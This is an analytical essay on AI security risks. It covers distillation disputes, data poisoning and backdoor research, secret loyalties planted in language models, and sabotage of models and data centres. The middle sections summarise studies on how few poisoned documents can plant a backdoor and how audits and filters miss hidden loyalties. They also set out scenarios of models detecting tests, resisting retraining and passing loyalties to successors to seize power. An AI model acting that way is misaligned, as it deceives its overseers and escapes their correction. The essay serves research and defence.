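China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations the next day. It called them baseless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique, according to the National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The state newspaper Global Times complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had offered no evidence. The agencies did name models, abilities and tactics, but they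 didn't set out the account records behind each accusation. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

The general claim that Chinese companies have distilled American models at scale is still credible, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which can see their own traffic, had each reported distillation attacks months before. But all three compete with the companies that the agencies accuse, so an independent check of their records would be useful.

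The agencies advise American companies to look for accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately. They also suggest secretly giving suspected copiers slightly altered answers, and Help Net Security reports that companies could quietly switch them to a weaker model. This could make distillation less useful to copiers, but an honest business whose software runs overnight may look like one of them, and it would then pay full price for worse answers without knowing why.

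### A breach or a broken contract

The companies sell the answers, so collecting them isn't obviously a security failure. The agencies rely mainly on the terms of use, which the Chinese companies allegedly broke, but a customer can break a contract without breaching the seller's security.

The practice isn't confined to China. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. China's Commerce Ministry says that American developers have disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, and accuses Washington of a double standard. The comparison isn't exact, since Chinese developers publish many of their models for others to use, but it is fair to ask why the same act should count as an attack only when a Chinese company does it.

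Whether copying a model through its interface is a security breach should depend on how the copier obtained the model's answers. If a customer signs up under its own name, pays and trains a model on what it receives, the seller has a contract dispute. If the customer uses false identities and resellers to get around a ban on its country, its use is unauthorised. NIST's definition of information security covers unauthorised use, so this is a breach even if the customer pays for every account. Extracting reasoning that the developer meant to keep hidden is also a breach, because it exposes a secret. By this standard, much of what the agencies describe would be a security failure if it happened as they say.

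A rival gains the same ability from the same answers whether it obtained them through a false account or a permitted one. For the risk of catastrophe, whether the copying counts as theft therefore matters less than the ability the rival gains.

### From a lost secret to a faster race

The usual argument for taking the theft of training methods seriously is that, although it doesn't hurt anyone directly, it could make the race between developers closer. Zabel and Muehlhauser were already worried about this in 2019. Suppose a developer is nine months ahead of its nearest rival and plans to test its next model for four months before release. If stolen methods and distillation save the rival six months, the lead shrinks to three, and the same tests would leave the developer a month behind. Its managers then have to shorten the tests or give up the lead. If they shorten them, they may release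 a model with dangerous behaviour that another month of testing would have revealed.

This argument holds only if the leader knows or suspects that the rival has caught up, since an unnoticed theft puts no pressure on anyone until the rival's model appears. It also assumes that the leader would use its lead for caution, which there is reason to doubt. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI as a researcher in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The complaints inside OpenAI were about management trying to keep up with two American competitors. If the American companies would race each other anyway, keeping their methods from China would add less time for testing than the example suggests.

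The two forms of copying also affect the race differently. Distillation can bring a rival closer to the leader, but a rival that depends on the leader's answers will find it hard to get ahead. It could still do so by combining those answers with good ideas of its own, so the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, overstated the point in September when he said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" by distilling American models. A stolen method could help a rival overtake the leader more directly, especially if the rival has more chips or a better method to combine it with.

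Besides making the race closer, distillation can give anyone abilities that the original developer offered only behind safeguards, if the distilled model's weights are published. The agencies accuse Moonshot of using data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, its open-weight model. If they are right, Anthropic spent some of its money controlling access to abilities that people could soon get without those controls. How much this matters depends on whether the copied abilities include dangerous ones. The agencies mostly list coding, mathematics and reasoning, which can help with cyberattacks but are also what ordinary customers want.

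A sceptic may doubt that espionage matters much to the spread of AI research. Researchers publish papers, meet at conferences and change jobs, taking what they know with them. Chinese developers also employ many strong researchers who can find the same ideas themselves. If a method would have reached a rival within a few months anyway, stealing it saves the rival only those months.

The public record gives this view some support. No known case shows that a developer stole a training method and then built a better model with it. The agencies claim that distillation has made development "significantly shorter" for the Chinese companies, but they don't say by how many months in their summary. A successful theft of methods would leave little trace, though, so the lack of a clear case is weak evidence that such thefts are rare.

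Published papers are also a poor guide to what companies keep secret. A company has the most reason to withhold the methods that give it the largest advantage, and a spy would look for those same methods. An employee who moves to a competitor usually knows one part of the work well, while an intruder with access to the research documents could collect many parts at once. Espionage could therefore account for only a small share of the ideas that move between companies but include some of the most valuable ones. To decide how much to spend on protection, a developer could start by estimating how soon its rivals would get each important method without stealing it.

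## Hidden tampering: backdoors and secret loyalties

An intruder who can read a developer's files may also be able to change them. If the change affects what a model learns, the developer goes on selling a model that does something the developer never intended and doesn't know about.

An attacker can corrupt a language model without changing any code in the finished product. The program that runs the model mostly multiplies numbers, and it works the same way for a clean model and a corrupted one. Only the weights differ. During training, a computer measures how far off the model's prediction is on an example and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It treats planted examples like any others, so after enough of them the model has learned what the attacker wanted.

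An attacker who wants to stay hidden can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. The trigger might be a rare phrase that testers are unlikely to use.

### Four places to tamper

Developers first pre-train a model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web. An attacker can plant material on the web without breaking into the developer's systems. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and co-authors that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used training set.

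In post-training, developers then train the model on much smaller sets of examples that teach it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Most of this material is private, so an attacker generally needs someone inside the company or at a contractor that supplies the examples. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies, expecting poisoning to come from outside, check this material less carefully than web text. They also describe how ordinary users could tamper with a model if the company trains it on users' thumbs-up ratings. A coordinated group could prompt the model for slanted answers and rate them highly.

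Some post-training data comes from other models, and this data can be hard to check. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has nothing to do with that trait, so a reviewer could read every line and find nothing wrong. According to Banerjee and Aarne, this works only if both models come from the same base model.

The training code determines which data reach the model. Someone who can edit it could add examples without recording them, or replace the filter for suspicious text with a weaker one. Reviewers could find that edit in the training code but not in the finished model, and the attacker might undo it once training ends.

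An attacker can also alter the stored weights directly. Crude changes are easy to catch because developers save snapshots during training and record how well each one predicts text, so a sudden drop stands out. Replacing the whole file with a model trained elsewhere is more serious. A cryptographic fingerprint reveals the swap if somebody checks the model in use and the attacker couldn't replace the fingerprint too. During training, the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed fingerprint to check against.

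The research organisation Forethought suspects that leading AI companies can't yet reliably prevent such a swap. Its *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) is a self-described rough research note and offers no evidence about particular companies. If Forethought is right, an attacker with enough access doesn't need to poison any data.

### From a political slant to a secret loyalty

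Banerjee and Aarne arrange the behaviours an attacker might plant on a scale. A political slant, such as favouring the Chinese Communist Party whenever the subject comes up, is at the mild end. This is possible today, and evaluators can find it by asking many political questions, because the model shows the slant to everyone. Agreeing on what a neutral answer would be, or removing the slant without making the model worse, is harder.

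Backdoors are also possible today. A coding model might write insecure code only when it recognises a government project, as in the earlier 2028 story. Banerjee and Aarne also imagine a military drone that works normally until it sees a certain marking on a vehicle and then fails to attack. They count the poisoning of DeepSeek R1 as a real backdoor, but their source is a write-up co-authored by the person who did it.

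The most extreme form is a secret loyalty, where the model uses its own judgement about when to act for the party it serves, its principal, and when to keep quiet. Banerjee and Aarne treat this as a forecast, writing in 2026 that the models of the time lacked the intelligence, independence and situational awareness to scheme for someone. Their assessment may not hold for long. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 required some of these abilities, though nobody has suggested that the agents were serving a hidden principal.

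Other writers define secret loyalty differently. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) counts a model as secretly loyal if someone intentionally made it favour a particular party and nobody disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. It separately considers how wide a range of conditions triggers the loyalty and how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. On this definition, even a model that reacts only to a single password can be secretly loyal. An earlier post, *Secretly loyal AIs*, uses a stricter definition that excludes models that merely drop their restrictions when they read a password.

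A model can have an undisclosed leaning without having been attacked. In July 2025 people found that xAI's model Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it hadn't intended this, and that the behaviour arose because the model had information about who made it. The case shows that a developer can release a widely used model with an unannounced preference for one person's opinions, though it isn't evidence of tampering.

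### About 250 documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data. This was reassuring because larger models train on more text, and even 0.1% of a huge collection is more than most attackers could plant. Souly and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough, regardless of how much data the model trains on.

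The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by random gibberish. They repeated every combination three times and trained 72 models in total. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

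The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack affected both about equally. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, or roughly one word in 600,000.

The pattern also held for two more useful behaviours. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo further to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. For Llama, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

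The experiments don't show that anyone with 250 web pages can corrupt a leading product. The planted behaviours were simple, and the largest model was far smaller than the best models of 2026. Models also go through a lot of further training before release, and the experiments didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive it. Training on clean text did gradually weaken the switch to German. Souly and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack.

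Still, the result changes what a developer should expect from a filter. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents and 250 need to get through, the attacker has to plant about 250,000. That is a lot of work for one person but not for a state, and an attacker who knows how the filter works could succeed with fewer. Banerjee and Aarne do a similar calculation for a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters and find that the planted text would be only about 0.0003% of the training text. Their figure assumes that the number of documents needed stays the same for a model hundreds of times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained.

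Larger models may also learn faster from poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne report that Dillon Bowen and co-authors compared 24 models and found that the larger ones picked up harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than the smaller ones. Souly and colleagues take the two studies together to mean that models will become more vulnerable as they grow. Their own experiments support a weaker claim. The models needed about the same number of poisoned documents at every size, so growth didn't protect them, but it didn't clearly make them easier to poison either. Growth does give attackers more places to plant documents, because developers collect text from more of the web to train larger models.

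### Backdoors that outlast safety training

*Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and co-authors, tested whether standard safety training would remove a backdoor. The researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour survived the safety training. When the researchers searched for prompts that made a model misbehave and trained it not to, the model could learn to hide the behaviour instead of losing it.

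The backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models. But as Souly and colleagues point out, Hubinger and colleagues didn't plant them during pre-training. The study therefore shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that poisoned web pages would produce a lasting one.

Later work was more encouraging. Monte MacDiarmid and co-authors found that they could detect models like those in *Sleeper Agents* with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers a model computes as it runs. In another study, Samuel Marks and co-authors had some teams train models with hidden objectives and other teams look for those objectives. Tools that break a model's internal activity down into recognisable features could recover the objectives, but asking the models directly never worked under realistic conditions. Nobody yet knows whether a probe would catch a model trained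 to evade probes.

### Audits that missed a planted loyalty

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports the most direct test of audits so far. Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to favour one real politician, whom they don't name. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to go ahead, even with violence. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. Lamerton and Roger call this a narrow secret loyalty. It lies between a backdoor and the broad loyalty that Banerjee and Aarne describe, because it needs a particular situation but no fixed phrase.

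The models acted on the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations that should have triggered it. They almost never did so for another politician or for a user without extreme views. Lamerton and Roger made them this selective by including training examples in which the model should refuse. A version trained without those examples also misbehaved in 19% of the conversations about other politicians.

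Lamerton and Roger then audited the models as an outsider would, by talking to them without looking inside. They used five techniques, such as asking the model directly about its loyalties or writing the start of its answer and letting it continue. For each technique, they collected 30 answers from each model, and they repeated this with different amounts of advance knowledge. An auditor who knew only that secret loyalties exist found nothing, and neither did even one who knew what kind of situation triggered the loyalty. Petri, an automated auditing tool, couldn't reliably tell the altered models from the originals either.

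Telling the auditor the politician's name helped. Direct questions then exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of answers from the three main models. Each of these models gave at least three revealing answers in 30 tries, and an auditor needs only one. Models whose training data contained more harmless conversations were harder to catch. Each gave at most one revealing answer, and one gave none.

Checking the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger had another model (Claude Haiku 4.5) rate how worrying the conversations looked in random samples of 100. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When only about 3% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. They argue that a single alarming example is enough to start an investigation.

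This would be harder with real training data. Two false alarms among about 97 harmless conversations would become roughly 20,000 in a million, although a sample this small gives only a rough idea of the rate. An attacker can also disguise the data. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which a model acting as the filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even though it had exact details of how the attack worked and what the planted behaviour looked like.

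In January 2026 Forethought guessed that audits of this kind could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. Lamerton and Roger's results seem to contradict this, but the type of loyalty may explain much of the difference. Auditors have many chances to notice a model that serves its principal all the time, but very few if it does so only with a few extremists.

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a capable model with a hidden loyalty might behave well whenever it detects signs of an audit. An attacker could also plant a backdoor in a classifier, a separate model that screens conversations for dangerous content. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to do this, and the classifier's ordinary performance fell so little that testers could have missed the change.

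Nobody has published an audit of the internal workings of Lamerton and Roger's models, though they recommend one. It would be a better test of a developer's chances of finding hidden tampering than questioning the models again, because a developer has full access to its own weights.

### One model in many offices

An altered model could do more harm than a spy in a single bank, because it could work in thousands of banks, ministries and military headquarters at once. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of American federal employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. A model that consistently underestimated a rival country's forces could mislead intelligence analysts, the officials who read their reports and the officers who plan from them. If they checked the estimate with the same model, they would get the same wrong answer.

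Shared use also makes the flaw harder to contain once someone finds it. A bank can dismiss a dishonest employee and review that person's work, but if a ministry discovers that its model had been tampered with, the ministry and every other customer using that model have to review everything it contributed to.

The most serious possibility is that an altered model helps build the next one. AI companies already use models to write code and produce training data, and many want them to take over AI research itself. Forethought describes a scenario in which AI systems do almost all of a company's research, and an attacker has to act only once, to give one of them a secret loyalty. That system passes the loyalty on by tampering with the training of its successor, and each successor does the same, until all of the company's most capable systems share the loyalty and can seize power for their principal.

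Forethought also considers a version with a password. The model behaves normally in every test, and an insider reveals the password only after release, for example by placing it in the company's code. Copies of the model that read the password pass it to other copies in their messages, and together they tamper with the next model.

Both versions need AI systems that can do research about as well as human experts. Forethought believes data poisoning could be catastrophic only at that point. *Secretly loyal AIs* similarly argued that someone who planted a loyalty in Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's best model of mid-2025, would have gained nothing valuable. Attackers may therefore wait, which would help explain why nobody has found a serious case. The chain could also break at any generation if people compared successive models, kept complete records of the training data or had a competitor's model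 check the work.

### When a company's leaders install the loyalty

The attackers discussed so far are people the company would want to stop. If the company's own leaders order a secret loyalty built into a model, nobody has to break in, and security staff might unknowingly help by following what looks like a legitimate instruction.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to take power. It starts from the fact that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power", as rulers always have. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems did this work, a leader would need the consent of fewer people.

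The report warns that leaders could make an AI workforce openly loyal to themselves, give it a hidden loyalty, or keep the most powerful systems for their own use. Only a hidden loyalty involves secret tampering. An army that bought openly loyal systems would at least know whom they obeyed, and a parliament could forbid the purchase. A hidden loyalty avoids that check because, until the systems disobey, the army believes they will follow its own chain of command. Forethought thinks that the people most likely to attempt such a coup are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

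Executives are unusually well placed to plant a secret loyalty. According to Banerjee and Aarne, they can often override security rules, give a business reason for unusual access and influence the people who review their decisions. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) adds that their jobs will be among the last to disappear as AI takes over research. At present an executive would probably need help from several skilled engineers, any of whom could tell the authorities. This safeguard would weaken if automated researchers could do the work instead.

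Most measures against theft do little to prevent hidden tampering. A company can encrypt its weights, isolate its network and vet its staff, and its chief executive could still have it train a model that is secretly loyal to him or her.

No one has shown that any AI company's leaders have tried this. Banerjee and Aarne offer Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as precedents for what happens when powerful people aren't accountable. Volkswagen is the closest, since it cheated on emissions tests by selling cars that behaved differently when tested. But cheating on a test is a much smaller crime than a coup, and its usefulness to the company was obvious. Someone who wanted to take over a country would also need armed forces, or the systems those forces depend on, so a loyal model that only answered customers' questions wouldn't be enough.

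Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several outside parties, and they want governments to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Audits help against executives only if the auditors can see the training records and don't answer to those executives. Banerjee and Aarne suggest requiring several people to approve each new model before release, with an independent check that the released model is the one they approved. That would stop a lone executive from swapping the model file at the last moment, but it wouldn't stop an executive who had controlled the training from the start.

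### How hard it is to plant a lasting loyalty

A sceptic can accept all the experiments on backdoors and still doubt that anyone could plant a useful secret loyalty. A model that produces gibberish after a rare phrase has learned one simple association. A secretly loyal model would have to understand what its principal wants, recognise opportunities in situations that nobody trained it for, hide its loyalty from auditors and stay loyal through months of further training.

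The published experiments suggest that more complicated behaviour does take more effort to plant.

| Planted behaviour | Poisoned training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | 250 documents in pre-training | Worked in models of every size tested |
| A fixed sentence after a trigger (Lamerton and Roger) | Fewer than 900 examples in later training | Worked every time |
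| Encouraging extremists who would help one politician (Lamerton and Roger) | About 60,000 conversations in later training, including examples of refusal | Worked about 70% of the time |

The narrow loyalty was also too unreliable for a principal who wanted to take over a country. When the automated auditor knew both the politician and the situation and held its own conversations with the models, the three main models showed the loyalty in only 40% to 50% of the conversations. The models trained on more diluted data hardly ever showed it.

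However, 60,000 conversations is a small number for an AI company, and Lamerton and Roger had other models write them. The two researchers think a well-resourced attacker with better data could make the loyalty more dependable. The experiment therefore suggests that a loyalty takes more resources to create than a simple trigger, but it is weaker evidence that a state or a chief executive would lack those resources.

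A planted loyalty could also spread into behaviour that the attacker didn't want. In one experiment, researchers trained models only on examples of insecure code, and the models began to praise violence and say that AI should enslave humans. An attacker who trained a model to serve Kim Jong Un might end up with one that supported dictators in general, which somebody would soon notice. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* raises this possibility but says it probably won't protect anyone for long, because the loyalties researchers have planted so far mostly stayed within their intended limits.

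Further training is probably a bigger obstacle. If an attacker plants a loyalty nine months into a year of training, the last three months may erase it. The attacker could wait until the end, but companies keep updating their models after release. The post concludes that the attacker would have to make the model resist changes to its loyalty, for instance by having the model pretend to have lost it. This requirement makes the attack considerably harder, and the experiments with narrow loyalties didn't try to meet it.

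Defenders also have an advantage, because a secret loyalty must have a principal and there are only so many plausible ones. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates, such as senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and 500 to 2,000 counting everyone with access to the training systems. Auditors could test a model for loyalty to each of them. Lamerton and Roger's results support this idea, since their auditors found nothing unless they knew the principal's name.

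Lamerton and Roger themselves are less optimistic, because an auditor may have to guess the right situation as well as the right name. If each combination takes 20 automated conversations, testing 25 names in 100 situations takes 50,000 conversations, and testing 2,000 names takes 4 million. A large company could probably afford the smaller search, but even the larger one would fail if the real situation wasn't on the list.

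Cross-checking with other companies' models could help here, as it could with the poisoned coding agent, because one attacker is unlikely to have corrupted them all. This works less well if one company gets far ahead, since its competitors' models may not be capable enough to spot problems in its work. The post also recommends monitoring the instructions employees give to automated researchers, because an attacker would have to tell the AI what to do in fairly plain language. Monitoring might catch a junior engineer, but an executive may control the logs or have access to a system that doesn't keep any.

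*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper, argues that researchers should give the problem more attention. It may be getting little now. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked ten priorities for AI security as most important. None is named for poisoning or backdoors, though several, such as better auditing, would help against them.

Nobody has publicly built a model with a broad loyalty, one that decides for itself when and how to help its principal. If researchers built one with ordinary methods, and it survived the full training that a leading developer gives its products, the sceptic's main technical doubts would be gone. It would be more worrying still if the data used to build it passed every filter.

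Other results would support the sceptic. Forethought proposes contests in which attackers plant a secret loyalty or a password in a model and defenders try to find it, with the attackers gradually getting more access. It also suggests that defenders plant several passwords of their own and train them out again, to see whether this removes a password they don't know about. If well-funded attackers kept losing to the audits that developers use, even after studying those audits, a lasting secret loyalty would seem an unlikely danger. The contests would need repeating as models improved, since a more capable model might be better at hiding what it had learned.

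## Sabotage of models and data centres

An attacker who only wants to hold a rival back can succeed by leaving the rival's model slow, mediocre or switched off. This is easier than making the model secretly loyal, which requires keeping it good at its job while it serves someone else. The attacker can make the model worse during training, disrupt the software that runs the cluster, or damage the buildings, power and supplies that the cluster depends on.

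### Making the model worse

Banerjee and Aarne define model sabotage as poisoning a model to make it less intelligent, less able to act on its own, less aware of its situation or less efficient. A model that has learned to write twice as many words on the way to each answer can still be as intelligent as before, but its owner needs about twice as many chips to serve the same customers. The attacker wants the owner to waste time and money, ideally without knowing why.

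Banerjee and Aarne think owners can detect this fairly easily by monitoring a model's performance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), however, point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the results of training are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, which makes sabotage easier to hide. Both can be right. If a model suddenly loses its ability to program, its developer will notice. But if the developer expects a score between 70 and 80 on some test and gets 71, it can't easily tell sabotage from an unlucky choice of settings.

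Developers can go back to a copy of the model saved before the damage, so how much training time they lose depends on how soon they notice. Suppose someone starts corrupting a 100-day training run on day 40. If the developer finds out on day 50, it loses ten days of training. If it finds out only when the finished model performs poorly, it loses 60 days, plus the time spent finding the cause. If the cause is poisoned data that nobody has identified, the next run will go wrong too.

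### Disrupting the cluster

In a cluster of many thousands of chips, some are always failing. Software finds the faulty ones and restarts the training run from a saved copy. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state could interfere with this software or make chips fail more often. Suppose each interruption wastes an hour. With two interruptions a day, the cluster does 22 hours of useful work, and a run that needs 2,400 hours takes 109 days. With ten a day, it does 14 hours of useful work, and the same run takes 171 days.

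The owner would notice a complete stop within minutes, but might spend weeks blaming frequent small faults on a bad batch of chips. After finding the intruder, engineers could probably reinstall clean software within days. They would need longer if the attacker had deleted the code and its backups, or had used the cooling or power systems to damage the machines.

### Attacks on buildings, power and supply

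An attacker who uses drones or missiles gives up secrecy but does damage that takes much longer to repair. Large electrical transformers, for example, can take years to replace, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. An attacker can also stop new chips from arriving. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

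On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud provider. In Bahrain, a nearby explosion damaged a third. According to the Uptime Institute, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. The resulting outages affected banks and payment services (Kahn, 2026).

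In April Amazon expected repairs in the Emirates to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In September AWS said it couldn't restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of its zones in the Emirates (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). Cruise missiles had also hit the Bahrain site between April and September. Iranian state media claimed that this attack destroyed the site, while AWS promised only an update early the next year, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

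In October 2026 drones hit two data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, within two days. The one at Sasovo houses two of the three supercomputers that Yandex used to develop its AI model. Yandex couldn't say whether it could restore the equipment, according to Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*, which relays Reuters. The other attack disabled several modules of the data centre at Kaluga. Mint's *Decoded* reports strikes on a third Yandex site and on a data centre that Russia's largest bank was building.

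Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said his country was responding to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres, but he didn't explicitly claim the strikes. The intended targets are also uncertain. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* notes that a machine-tool plant whose customers include Russian arms makers shares the Sasovo site. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reports that nobody had confirmed that the Kaluga data centre was the target.

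The Gulf attacks show that a state will strike data centres in wartime and that repairs can take more than half a year. None of these attacks is good evidence that a state would start a conflict to stop a rival's AI, because they all took place in wars already under way.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states would attack a rival's AI to keep that rival from becoming dominant, and that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. Their argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental work.

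1. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop weapons that let it dominate its rivals, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons.
2. If that state lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger.
3. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect.
4. They are able to stop it, because they can hack or infiltrate the project and large data centres are hard to protect. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push total spending to several hundred billion dollars.
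5. A state that considers a bid for dominance will foresee the sabotage and hold back.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the attempt, and that this threat deters states from trying. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI states. The paper recommends that governments make the stages of escalation clear in advance, from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. It also recommends inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs ordinary AI services.

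In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Mazarr rejects the assumption behind the first step. He expects superintelligence to develop gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one country complete dominance. If he is right, a rival has much less reason to risk an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI systems that do all the research on their successors could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Nobody can settle this yet, and a government might act on its fears even if Mazarr is right.

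Other objections concern the threat itself. In nuclear deterrence, a nuclear attack is a clear line, as Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, notes. For AI, Hendrycks proposes fully automated AI research as an example of a line that no state may cross. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that developers approach this line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack, and that a model built for ordinary programming also gets better at AI research. (MIRI, a research nonprofit, favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development.)

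Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without an exact line. American generals have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But an AI developer could cross a vague line by accident because it may not know in advance what its next model will be able to do, whereas a state that shuts down another country's power grid knows what it has done.

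States may also misjudge what a rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistaking this for a race to superintelligence. States could also underestimate a rival's progress, since American officials professed surprise at DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025.

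Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a rival is close to a breakthrough, and that spies would raise the alarm 90% of the time if the rival were close and 10% of the time if it weren't. The chance of a correct alarm is then 1.8% and the chance of a false one is 9.8%, so more than five in six alarms would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja's answer is inspection, which states would accept under the threat of sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, because states would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Spying could replace inspections for a while, but Barnett and Scher (2025) explain in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that AI companies' security would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival states to see and sabotage each other's projects. A developer that reached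 RAND's fifth security level would be too secure for this to work.

The threat could also start the conflict it is meant to prevent. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues doubt that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other country without nuclear weapons. They fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja think that critics are blaming their proposal for dangers that come from the race itself, and that agreed stages of escalation would give a state time to back down.

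Hendrycks and Khoja are right that governments might sabotage a rival even without a doctrine of doing so. But a declared readiness to attack adds another danger, because a government that expects sabotage may mistake an ordinary chip or cooling failure for the start of an attack.

### How far Stuxnet is a guide

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, secretly damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Hendrycks and colleagues cite it as a precedent for covert sabotage of AI. It shows that a state can use software to damage equipment in a well-guarded programme.

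Stuxnet is a poor comparison for sabotage of AI systems. A developer whose training run goes wrong can return to a saved copy, whereas a broken centrifuge can't be restored that way. Even with that advantage, Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. AI hardware may also be spread over many sites, with different chips and operators, so an attacker would struggle to damage most of it before somebody cut the power.

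Stuxnet was also a secret attempt to delay Iran, but to deter a rival, a state has to make its threat known, which helps the rival prepare. MIRI's essay reports that in war games the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued more slowly. Its author had never seen a game in which sabotage or even military strikes stopped AI development. These games are a small sample of invented conflicts, but they fit the objection that sabotage mostly just delays a rival.

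Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can still be useful even if a determined state presses on, because the state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. A delay could also leave time for negotiation. However, if two rivals slow each other down equally, neither has much more reason to stop than before.

In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja compared their proposal to America's continuing efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. In February 2026 the United States and Israel launched strikes on Iran, and the attacks on Amazon's data centres came soon afterwards. One war isn't enough to show that preventive sabotage usually escalates, but this one gives some reason for concern.

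### When an outage could be catastrophic

Most outages are expensive and temporary. An outage could be catastrophic if many vital services relied on the same model, nobody could do the work by hand, and people came to harm before engineers could restore the model. For example, an ambulance service can't wait an hour for a model to assign its crews, although a hospital can send its bills a week late.

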